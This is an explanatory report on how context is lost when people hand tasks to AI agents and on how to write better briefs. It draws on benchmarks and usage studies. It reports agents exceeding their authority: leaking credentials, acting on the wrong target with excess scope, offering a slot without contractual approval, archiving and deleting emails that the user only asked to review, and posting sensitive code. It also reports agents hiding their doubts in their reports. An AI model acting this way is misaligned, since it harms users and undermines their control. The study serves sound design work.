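# Handoffs between people and AI agents: how context is lost and assumptions enter, and how to design against it

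## What a handoff is and where information gets lost

A handoff is the transfer of a task, or of its result, from one person or AI agent to another. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, web browsers and email. A person describes the task in a few sentences, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and the person gets back a finished product and a short account of how it went. One delegated job therefore has at least two handoffs, at the start and at the end, and a long job can have many more. The recipient knows only what the sender passed on, plus what they can look up or guess.

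People began to delegate far more work this way in 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed usage of Codex, an agent that OpenAI, their employer or client, first built for programming. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. About a fifth of them were office workers who weren't programmers, and they mostly used it to make documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). People also delegated larger tasks. Among those with individual accounts, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose within months from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated those hours from a 0.1% sample of users, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact levels. Still, only a minority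 of users delegate to agents. Over four weeks, fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on business plans.

### What an agent has to work with

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests, and limits what those calls may do. The harness first gives the model the user's message, any standing instructions, and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a database query. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

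The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and its size is limited. The model also has general knowledge from training, such as what a subscription is and how to write a query, but that knowledge doesn't include which of a company's two tables the accounts department trusts. A local fact like that can affect the work only if it reaches the window. Either somebody writes it into the brief or into a file that the harness loads, or the agent looks it up, which it will do only if something in the window gives it a reason to. What the manager and the lawyers agreed on the phone this morning is not in the window. On long jobs the window also fills, and the harness then drops or condenses older text, so a fact that was present in the first hour may be missing in the third.

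In an invented example, a manager at a subscription business tells an agent, "Email our lapsed subscribers the renewal offer."

| Fact | Figure or status |
|---|---|
| Lapsed subscribers according to the customer database | 4,200 |
| Lapsed subscribers according to the billing table, which is the correct source | 3,600, all of them among the 4,200 |
| People among the 3,600 whom the company must not contact | 150 |
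| Legal team's approval of the offer text | Not yet given |

The manager's sentence contains none of this. The agent should send nothing until the legal team approves the text, and then send 3,450 emails. An agent that trusts the customer database and sends at once will email 4,200 people, including 600 who have not lapsed and 150 whom the company must leave alone, all with text that the legal team has not approved. There may be no error message, because the query runs, the emails go out, and the number sent matches the number in the database.

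Usage data give some idea of how much a short message leaves the agent to decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

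Even when people decide the "what" and leave the "how" to the agent, the "how" can change the outcome. In the renewal offer example, which table to query looks like a detail of execution, but it determines who gets the email. People who know their subject also leave details to the agent. In sessions that the classifier rated as expert, each message set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in novice sessions. The rating depended partly on how precisely the user framed directions. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

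### What passes at each handoff

The first thing passed in a handoff is the brief, which is everything the agent is told about a task at the start. It is often longer than the message the user typed, because it includes standing instruction files. Codex users, for example, can attach "skills", reusable sets of instructions for a kind of task, so a colleague may have written part of a brief months earlier with another job in mind. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% by mid-June.

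What the person types still matters most at the start. In the Codex data, the first message of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to hand over the largest piece of work first and refine it afterwards, so the largest handoff happens when the agent has the least context.

Before it acts, an agent may return a plan, which lists the steps it intends to take, for the person to approve or correct. If the work stops before it is finished, the agent may write a handoff note for whoever continues, whether that is a person, a different agent or the same agent starting again with an empty context window. The work report comes at the end and is the agent's account of what it did and found. The trace is the record of the agent's steps and tool calls. It may include details missing from the report, such as a query against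 the customer database, which a reader will see only by opening the trace.

Delegation gives the agent discretion over all of these documents except the brief. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as handing over the authority to carry out a task and considerable choice about how to do it. The agent interprets the request, chooses the actions and decides how to report them. In the example, the agent that settled on 4,200 recipients also writes the only sentence about them that the manager is likely to read.

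### Common ground, and what writing takes away

Two people at neighbouring desks would probably not have sent those 4,200 emails. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) offer an explanation in *Grounding in Communication*. They define common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. Saying something does not by itself add it to common ground, because the listener must also give some evidence of having understood it. Only these two phases together make a contribution to the conversation. In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. By this account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked what he said and he had confirmed it.

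Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and it stops when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Nods, murmurs, continued attention and a relevant next remark all count as evidence of understanding. People demand more evidence when precision matters. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

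People also rely on the listener's help when they choose their words. A speaker will often give a rough description instead of working out a flawless one, because it takes less effort overall for the listener to repair it. In one of the transcripts, a speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the listener immediately suggests a name to check who that is. A colleague who heard "our lapsed subscribers" across a desk could do the same by asking "the ones on the billing list, you mean?", which would take two seconds and prevent 600 wrong emails.

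A written message gives the reader no such opening. Face to face, people share a place, see and hear each other, receive words as they are produced, can respond while the other is still speaking, and keep their turns in order. In Clark and Brennan's comparison of media, email and letters have none of these properties, but they let the reader reread the message and the writer revise it before sending, which speech does not. Written messages are harder to understand because the reader has to imagine the context. It also takes much more effort for the reader to repair misunderstandings and for people to change speakers, which leads them to pack more into each turn. The large opening requests in the Codex data fit that last prediction, although Johnston and colleagues did not test it.

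An agent's chat window is a milder case than a letter because the agent can answer in seconds, which allows a check like the colleague's. But people often send a brief and get nothing back until the job is done, so the check doesn't happen. In Clark and Brennan's scheme, a fitting next turn is good evidence of understanding. Here the next turn is 4,200 sent emails, and by the time the manager can tell whether the agent understood, it is too late to stop them. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which builds on the 1991 chapter, lists related habits that earlier research found harmful to grounding, including single-turn replies, overlong replies, and an uneven division of effort that leaves the person to do the work of alignment.

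Delegation between people often works even when the brief leaves things out. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, Bara (2026) attributes this to shared context, the delegate's ability to notice ambiguity, and unstated professional norms. For example, an experienced marketing assistant might know without being told that lawyers must review offers before they go out. Bara also makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter, but offers no data to support it.

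### Four losses

The renewal job can go wrong through omitted knowledge, meaning something the sender knew but did not pass on. Suppose the manager knows that billing is the table to trust and that the lawyers still have the text. The manager left both facts out of the sentence, probably because they seemed too obvious to mention.

An omission does no harm until the agent acts without the missing information. The agent could query both tables, see that they differ by 600, and ask. If it takes the customer database as the definition of "lapsed" instead, it has made an unintended assumption, which means it treats as settled something it was not told and did not check. Nobody at the company chose 4,200 over 3,600. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints from Reddit, and 276 of them were about agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking.

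Even when a brief states a condition clearly, a later handoff can weaken it. Suppose the manager does write, "Do not send until legal has approved the text." The agent drafts the email, runs out of room in its context window, and leaves a note for a second agent: "Offer text is with legal." The note is true, but it gives only the status of the text and omits the instruction to wait for approval. The second agent never saw that instruction, so it may treat the note as background and send the email.

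Uncertainty is mostly lost when an agent reports back. Perhaps the first agent noticed that the tables disagreed and picked the larger list with some doubt. If it reports only "Sent the renewal offer to 4,200 lapsed subscribers", the doubt remains only in the trace. The manager copies 4,200 into a forecast, a colleague divides the renewals by it to get a response rate, and neither has any reason to think the number is uncertain.

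Many agent failures fall outside these four. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 separate reports of failure. In the most common kind (15.4%), the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0%, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, though the information may have reached it intact. These shares reflect what people choose to post about, and they did not correlate with how often 73 experienced users in a follow-up survey reported encountering each failure. More relevant to handoffs, the survey participants considered the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice.

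## Writing the brief: finding and stating what the agent cannot know

The manager left the choice of table and the pending legal approval out of the renewal brief because they did not come to mind as things that needed saying. Two more sentences would have covered them, but advice to write fuller briefs doesn't address the difficulty of noticing what to add.

### Why authors overlook what they leave out

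The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example of recognising a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Some workplace knowledge is tacit in this strict sense, such as an editor's feel for which subject line will annoy customers. A brief can hardly describe that feel, but it can include a few past emails that the editor liked.

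The billing table is different because the manager could explain it if somebody asked. The obstacle is the curse of knowledge: people who know something find it hard to imagine the position of people who don't. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber introduced the term in 1989.

The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 study at Stanford University, described in Temple Law's *BRAIN LESSONS*. Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers heard the melody in their heads as they tapped and assumed their listeners had the same knowledge.

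*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports a similar effect in written messages. In five experiments, people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by email, which carries no gestures or intonation. Two of the experiments linked this to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. These experiments tested emotion and tone, and Newton's used songs, so neither study tested work instructions. But the mechanism carries over easily. A manager who reads "lapsed subscribers" thinks of the billing list at once, so the phrase looks complete to them.

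Rereading the brief won't help much, because the author brings the same knowledge to the second reading and needs an outside source to find what is missing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compile requirements that people might forget to state. The model extracted requirements from existing prompts for the same kind of task, listed ways the task could go wrong, and checked finished outputs for faults. A manager can do much the same in a few minutes by opening the instructions for last year's mailing, asking the agent how this one could go wrong, and recalling what needed correcting last time. It also helps to show the brief to a colleague from another department and ask exactly whom they would email.

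### What each kind of gap does to the work

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged briefs and measured the effect. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including audio transcription, meeting scheduling and setting directory permissions. Each task had one full brief and six damaged versions. Three versions made the goal (the required end result), the context (the inputs, sources and operational details) or the constraints ambiguous, so that more than one reading was reasonable. The other three removed key information about the goal, context or constraints.

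One of the tasks is to count the lines in a file. In its ambiguous-goal version, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The missing-goal version gives the file's location and some access rules but no instruction about what to do with the file.

Five models each ran in four harnesses, three times per version with a five-minute limit, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks scored every run for completion (the required output and steps) and for compliance with the intended constraints, including any missing from the damaged brief. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks. The last column counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, which largely determine a run's cost.

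| Brief | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
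| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Gaps in the goal or the context mostly left the work unfinished. When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs ended incomplete but broke no rule. Some of those agents had sensibly stopped to ask a question, but nobody answered questions during the experiment, so their runs counted as incomplete. So did runs in which the agent produced the right file but skipped a required validation step. Both features of the experiment make the damage look somewhat worse than it would be in an office. Ambiguous context increased token use the most, to 69% more than with a full brief, and Huang and colleagues think the agents may have spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources.

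The rows for ambiguous briefs are probably closer to ordinary work than the rows for missing information, because few people send an agent a file and no request. The renewal sentence has a fairly clear goal, but its context is ambiguous because two tables define "lapsed", and its constraints are missing.

A better model did not make up for a poor brief. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with full briefs, but they ranked fourth and fifth when Huang and colleagues averaged results across the six damaged versions of the briefs. A company that chooses its agent based on tests with full briefs may therefore choose the wrong one for the briefs its staff actually write.

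### Rules that nobody stated

A reader may object that every run in the last row was bound to fail, because no agent can obey a rule it was never given.

The materials for one scheduling task show this. The full brief forbids the agent to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and is not needed. The missing-constraint version drops both warnings. It also encourages the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and describes the tool as a way to get the complete packet for the task. A conscientious employee would probably open the packet too. The zero mostly reflects the test's design and is little evidence of whether agents are careless.

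The same row shows that agents finished 77.5% of these jobs, slightly more than with a full brief, and that every finished job broke a rule. A forgotten constraint is harder to notice than a forgotten goal, because the person gets back a finished product that looks just like a good one. Someone who forgets to state the goal will usually find out, because they get back a question or nothing usable.

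Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because they give the agent a hint. In the scheduling job, the ambiguous version forbids retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" and leaves the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. Across all tasks, 53.4% of runs with ambiguous constraints broke the intended rules. The test is still biased against the agent, because the new tool descriptions present the restricted material as part of the final submission. But real companies also have tools with bland names and careless descriptions, and an instruction like "be careful with customer data" is about as vague as the constraints in this test.

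The results also show how well clearly stated constraints work. Huang and colleagues examined the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness on 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available in every version. Sensitive data leaked in none of 99 runs with full briefs, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints, and 98 of 99 with constraints missing. The tool descriptions changed along with the briefs, so the wording of the request can't explain the whole difference. Still, the agent had access to the restricted tools in every version and didn't use them when the instructions were explicit.

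Based on this, Huang and colleagues advise that people with little time to write a brief think first about what the agent may and may not do, then about the required result, and then about the inputs. Constraints come first because agents rarely ask about them. Huang and colleagues did not test this advice, and their data don't show whether a rule works better at the top of a brief than at the bottom.

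### What models guess, and the cost of saying everything

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does no harm if the model meets it anyway. Yang and colleagues measured how often that happens. They chose 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and checked three models' outputs against all 20.

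Models guessed unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. A requirement counted as guessed if more than 98% of outputs met it. Models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, and guessed 70.7% of them. They did worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather, and guessed 22.9% of those.

People who write prompts seem to be poor judges of what a model will do without being told. Some of the 60 requirements came from developers' real prompts, and models guessed 65.2% of those when the prompt left them out. Much of what people write is therefore what the model does by default, roughly as we would expect from the tapping study. An instruction like "use a friendly tone" comes to mind more easily than a fact that sets the company apart.

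The 41.1% figure is almost certainly too high for local facts, because Yang and colleagues deliberately picked requirements that many developers would share, and models learn such conventions in training.

The model's guesses can also change when it is updated. The study compared successive versions of models from two families and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When gpt-4o moved from its May 2024 version to the August one, its outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. This matters little for a brief used once, because the user sees the result and can correct it, but it matters more for one that a department reuses every month. A reused brief may have worked only because the model's default happened to suit, so it may stop working after an update even if nobody has changed it.

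Even without an update, one good result doesn't show that the agent will succeed reliably. In the AM-Bench runs with ambiguous context, 42.9% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 14.2% succeeded all three times. With full briefs, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

Models follow requirements less reliably when a brief states many at once. Yang and colleagues also tested this, and found that when a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, gpt-4o met 85.0% of them and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim while obeying other formatting rules, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict with the rest. The researchers suggest that a model more easily neglects any one instruction as the list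 grows.

A search program got better results by leaving some requirements out of the prompt. It tried several combinations of requirements on sample inputs and kept the one whose outputs met the most requirements, whether or not the prompt stated them. For Llama 3.3, this raised the average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Such a search is too much work for one email, but anyone writing a brief should still use the space for what the model will not do unprompted.

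These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones appear to handle instructions better. In AM-Bench, models given full briefs complied with the constraints in 98.7% of runs. But those briefs were short, and the experiment did not compare one requirement with 19, so the results don't show how much crowding still affects current models.

### Standing instruction files

A fact that holds for every job, such as which table defines a lapsed subscriber, can go into a standing instruction file. Programmers use these files most, usually naming them AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help, and reports that more than 60,000 public code repositories contain one.

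The study's main test used 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four coding agents attempted each task with no file, with an agent-generated file, and with the developers' file. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes the study as showing reduced success, which is stronger than these figures support. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

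The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing software packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the repository, but it did not help agents reach the relevant files any sooner, presumably because they could find their way around without it.

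*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared no file, a file that was always loaded, and notes that the agent could look up on demand. Again there was no measurable benefit, because the agents failed for lack of coding skill rather than lack of knowledge about the repository. The evidence on cost is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports shorter running times and fewer output tokens with a file, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost, but the two studies used different agents and methods.

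The experiments show that a file adds little to a good brief for a programmer, but they don't show how much it would add to a one-sentence brief for a mailing. A marketing department therefore shouldn't take them as a reason to skip the file. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original task descriptions too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them as detailed specifications, which left few gaps for a file to fill. The score also counted only whether the code passed its tests, so an agent that passed every test while breaking a company rule would get full marks.

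The uv result is more useful here because it shows agents acting on a local convention they would otherwise almost never have followed. It fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to include only specific instructions that the agent can't find in the project's existing documentation. Such a file should include "Lapsed means lapsed in billing" but not a description of the company's history. Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the file current, because if the company moves its billing to a new system, an agent that follows instructions well will keep querying the old table.

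### Letting the agent search company records

Companies' contracts, handbooks and old email threads already contain much of what a brief omits, so an agent with access to them could in principle fill the gaps itself. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well that works. It puts agents into simulated organisations for one working day, in jobs from 60 occupations. The agent starts with a folder of the material a new employee would get, and receives work through mail, chat and a calendar. Other language models play the agent's colleagues, a total of 482 across the benchmark's 100 tasks.

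The scoring uses 566 checks, each for something the agent must or must not do. For every check, the designers had to cite where in the simulated company the agent could have learned what was expected, so the objection to the missing constraints in AM-Bench does not apply here.

Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which they could meet alone with the material they had. They passed 69.7% of the organisational checks, which depended on other people's authority, interests or secrets. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% in all three.

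In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced an advertiser's show. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the sales manager's written agreement before anyone offers a replacement slot. Astra 6.2 offered a slot without that agreement on two of its three workdays. Barres and colleagues later showed those two days to five models, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. The models approved in all 30 readings. One reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

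That answer suggests why access to records isn't enough. A contract clause protects the company only if the agent connects the clause with the email it is about to write, but offering a slot looks like an ordinary part of a programming director's job. Extra reasoning didn't help much with this kind of error. For the nine models that Barres and colleagues ran at two effort settings, the higher setting led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer cases of doing something forbidden.

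The benchmark is a limited guide to searching records. Barres and colleagues report no runs without the records, so their figures don't show how much the records contributed. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which makes the work harder than a random sample of office jobs. Professionals who took the agent's place also found the work hard, meeting 39.6% of the checks when working alone, though they were at an unfamiliar company with a clock running at eight times normal speed.

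A brief should state the relevant rule as well as name the document that contains it. An agent told only that "the contract is in the folder" has to notice for itself which clause matters. Writing "Under the contract, sales must agree in writing before we offer a slot" tells the agent which rule applies.

### Giving the purpose, and having the agent ask first

An instruction covers the cases its author foresaw, and stating its purpose helps the agent reason about the others. Suppose a subscriber lapsed last month and renewed this morning, after the billing table's last update. An agent told only to "email everyone marked as lapsed" has no reason to leave that person out. If it is also told that the offer is meant to win back people who have stopped paying, and it comes across the new payment, it can work out that the email would be a mistake.

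Stating the purpose of a task doesn't remove the need to state its constraints. An agent that knows only that the company wants its old subscribers back has, if anything, a reason to write to the 150 people it must not contact. It is also hard to judge from the experiments above how much stating a purpose improves results, because the "goal" that Huang and colleagues removed was the required end result. They did not vary whether the brief explained why anyone wanted that result.

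An interview before the work starts deals with the curse of knowledge more directly. The manager did not think to mention the billing table, but would have remembered it at once if asked, "Which list of lapsed subscribers is correct?"

An agent left to itself asks only about gaps it suspects. In AM-Bench, agents seldom asked anything when the constraints were missing, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions the agents did ask would have repaired little of the damage. The manager writing the brief can partly compensate by naming the topics: "Before you start, ask me about approvals, people we must not contact, and which sources to trust." The manager then has to remember only the general topic of approvals, which is much easier than remembering that this particular text is still with the lawyers. A company can put the same sentence in its standing instruction file so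 that managers don't have to remember the topics either.

### The renewal brief, rewritten

The table below expands the manager's seven words in the order that Huang and colleagues recommend, with the purpose next to the goal. The right-hand column shows what happens if the manager leaves out only that line.

| Line in the new brief | Gap it closes | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Send nothing until the legal team has approved the offer text in writing. They are still reviewing it." | Missing constraint: an approval | 3,450 emails may go out with text that nobody has approved |
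| "Do not email anyone on the do-not-contact list." | Missing constraint: people to leave alone | 3,600 emails, 150 of them to people the company must not contact |
| "The job is done when every other lapsed subscriber has received the approved text once." | Ambiguous goal: what counts as finished | The agent may stop at a draft, or send a reminder that nobody wanted |
| "We want to win back people who have stopped paying. Anyone who still pays should not get this offer." | Missing purpose | The agent has less to go on in cases that the other lines don't cover |
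| "Take the lapsed subscribers from the billing table. The customer database also marks people as lapsed, but it is wrong for hundreds of them." | Ambiguous context: two possible sources | The agent may use the database and send 4,050 emails, 600 of them to people who have not lapsed |
| "I expect about 3,450 recipients. If your number is very different, stop and ask me." | None of its own | An error in the other lines is less likely to come to light before the emails go out |

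The fifth line mentions the customer database, which the agent shouldn't use, because an agent that finds a second list with a plausible name might otherwise take it for a newer or fuller version. The last line is worth adding whenever the author knows roughly what the answer should look like, because it can catch mistakes the author didn't foresee. A wrong table, a faulty query and a misread exclusion list would all change the count.

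The new brief omits instructions to be polite, spell names correctly or put the offer in the body of the email, because a current model will very probably do all that anyway. The manager also doesn't need to type all six lines each time. The do-not-contact rule and the choice of table apply to every mailing, so they belong in the standing file. The state of the legal review changes from week to week, so the manager needs to include it in each message.

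## How agents fill the gaps in a brief

Even the six-line renewal brief leaves gaps, such as which address to use for a subscriber who has two. An agent that reaches such a gap can look for the answer, ask, stop, or choose an interpretation and continue. Agents often do the last of these, and often give no sign that they noticed the gap.

### Why agents carry on

A language model tends to write whatever its training has made likely to follow the text in its context window. If an agent is asked to email lapsed subscribers and finds a column named "lapsed" in the customer database, it will probably query that column, because that is the obvious next step. It may never consider another definition of "lapsed", because only one has come up.

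A study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, provides some evidence for this account. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced the words in these agents' search queries to their sources. When they removed details from a user's question, fewer of the search words came from the question. In most comparisons, more of the words were absent from the question, earlier searches and the documents the agent had found. Those words presumably came from the model's training, although the study inferred this only by ruling out the other sources.

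Another common explanation is that developers reward agents for finishing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards favour models that act over models that hold back. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rewards may favour working code because it is easier to measure than obedience to a user's limits. Many tests do favour finishing. AM-Bench counted a task as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask a question, and *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of unrequested actions by coding agents, points out that common coding tests give full credit even if the agent took unauthorised actions along the way. But none of these studies trained a model on different rewards and compared the results, so the effect on agents' behaviour is still conjecture.

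To guess, an agent also needs a plausible candidate. If someone asks an agent to delete "the old one" from a list of five files, one of the five will look older than the rest. In their logs, Ji and colleagues saw agents infer a plausible object from what was around them and act on it without confirming. Their experiment shows that a vague description of the object leads to wrong actions, but it doesn't show whether agents would have stopped if no plausible object had been available, because the researchers never removed the candidates.

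### Acting on the wrong object

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built by Ji and colleagues, consists of 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting out-of-date copies of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. For each task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction (2,208 in total) and kept the system and the correct action the same across all 32. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and how far a mistake would spread, which the researchers call the blast radius (two levels). The blast radius is small on a developer's own test system and large on a live system that customers use.

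Five combinations of harness and model attempted every version, with no approval step before any action. A program then compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on any object other than the intended one, including protected objects and those belonging to someone else. It recorded excess scope if the agent did more than the task required, even on the right target, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. A run was a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and committed neither violation.

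Across the five combinations, 27.0% to 46.3% of all scored runs included at least one violation. The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the introduction and detailed results show that this covers only runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5, for instance, committed a violation in 27.0% of all scored runs and succeeded safely in 21.4%. Every run with an action belongs to one of those two groups, so this agent acted in 48.4% of runs and committed a violation in 55.8% of those.

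The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each cell gives the rate at the clearest level, then at the vaguest. For blast radius, it gives the rate at the smaller level, then at the larger.

| What varied in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of the target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Statement of the intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
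| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most damage. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can recover from a loosely worded action when only one object fits, but lacks that help when several do. "Our lapsed subscribers" is a vague target of this kind, so the rewritten brief names the billing table.

More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the agents acted almost as often when the blast radius was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). A careful employee would slow down on hearing that a mistake would reach every customer. The agents did ask more questions as the target became vaguer. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas danger alone does not, but they did not test that explanation.

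Four of the five combinations used small models, Haiku 4.5 or Codex 5.1 mini, so the figures may understate how well the strongest agents perform. The fifth combination used DeepSeek-v4, which had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8% of all runs) and violations (46.3%), because it acted in 83.0% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%. The averages also depend on the mix of instructions, three quarters of which left the target at least partly open, probably a larger share than in most people's requests.

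### Answering a different question

When a research agent misreads a question, it produces a well-sourced report about something slightly different. That mistake is harder to notice than deleting the wrong file, which somebody will eventually miss.

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of research questions by collecting two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. The participants rewrote a question whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period, place or population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

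The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored each answer against the original question. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after patients have their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing the severity from a question about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema didn't lower the score, because the agent covered severe cases anyway.

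When the researchers removed everything they could, average scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. A reader who checks a report's references may therefore find them as good as usual, even though the report answers the wrong question.

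Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table shows the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, on the questions with the most information removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
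| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Agents stated assumptions more often in another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, but 48.0% to 80.0% of responses there still showed no awareness. DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR are fairly small models, and the agents' instructions didn't warn them that questions might be incomplete.

Some gaps leave no clue in the request, so not all of these responses should count as failures to notice. "What are the advantages of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding?" is a good question, and nothing in it suggests that the person had tonsils in mind. The renewal job contains both kinds of gap. An agent can see that the two tables disagree, but it has no clue about the legal review unless it comes across an email that mentions it.

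In three of the four types of stripped question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues think the agents may have noticed mainly the largest gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The result doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

### Doing more than the request covers

A brief can also leave open how far the agent's authority extends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Emily loses nothing important, so the agent would pass most safety tests, even though it made decisions when she had asked only for suggestions.

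To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions outside the request. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The test environment never blocked actions outside the request, and the agent could always finish the task without them.

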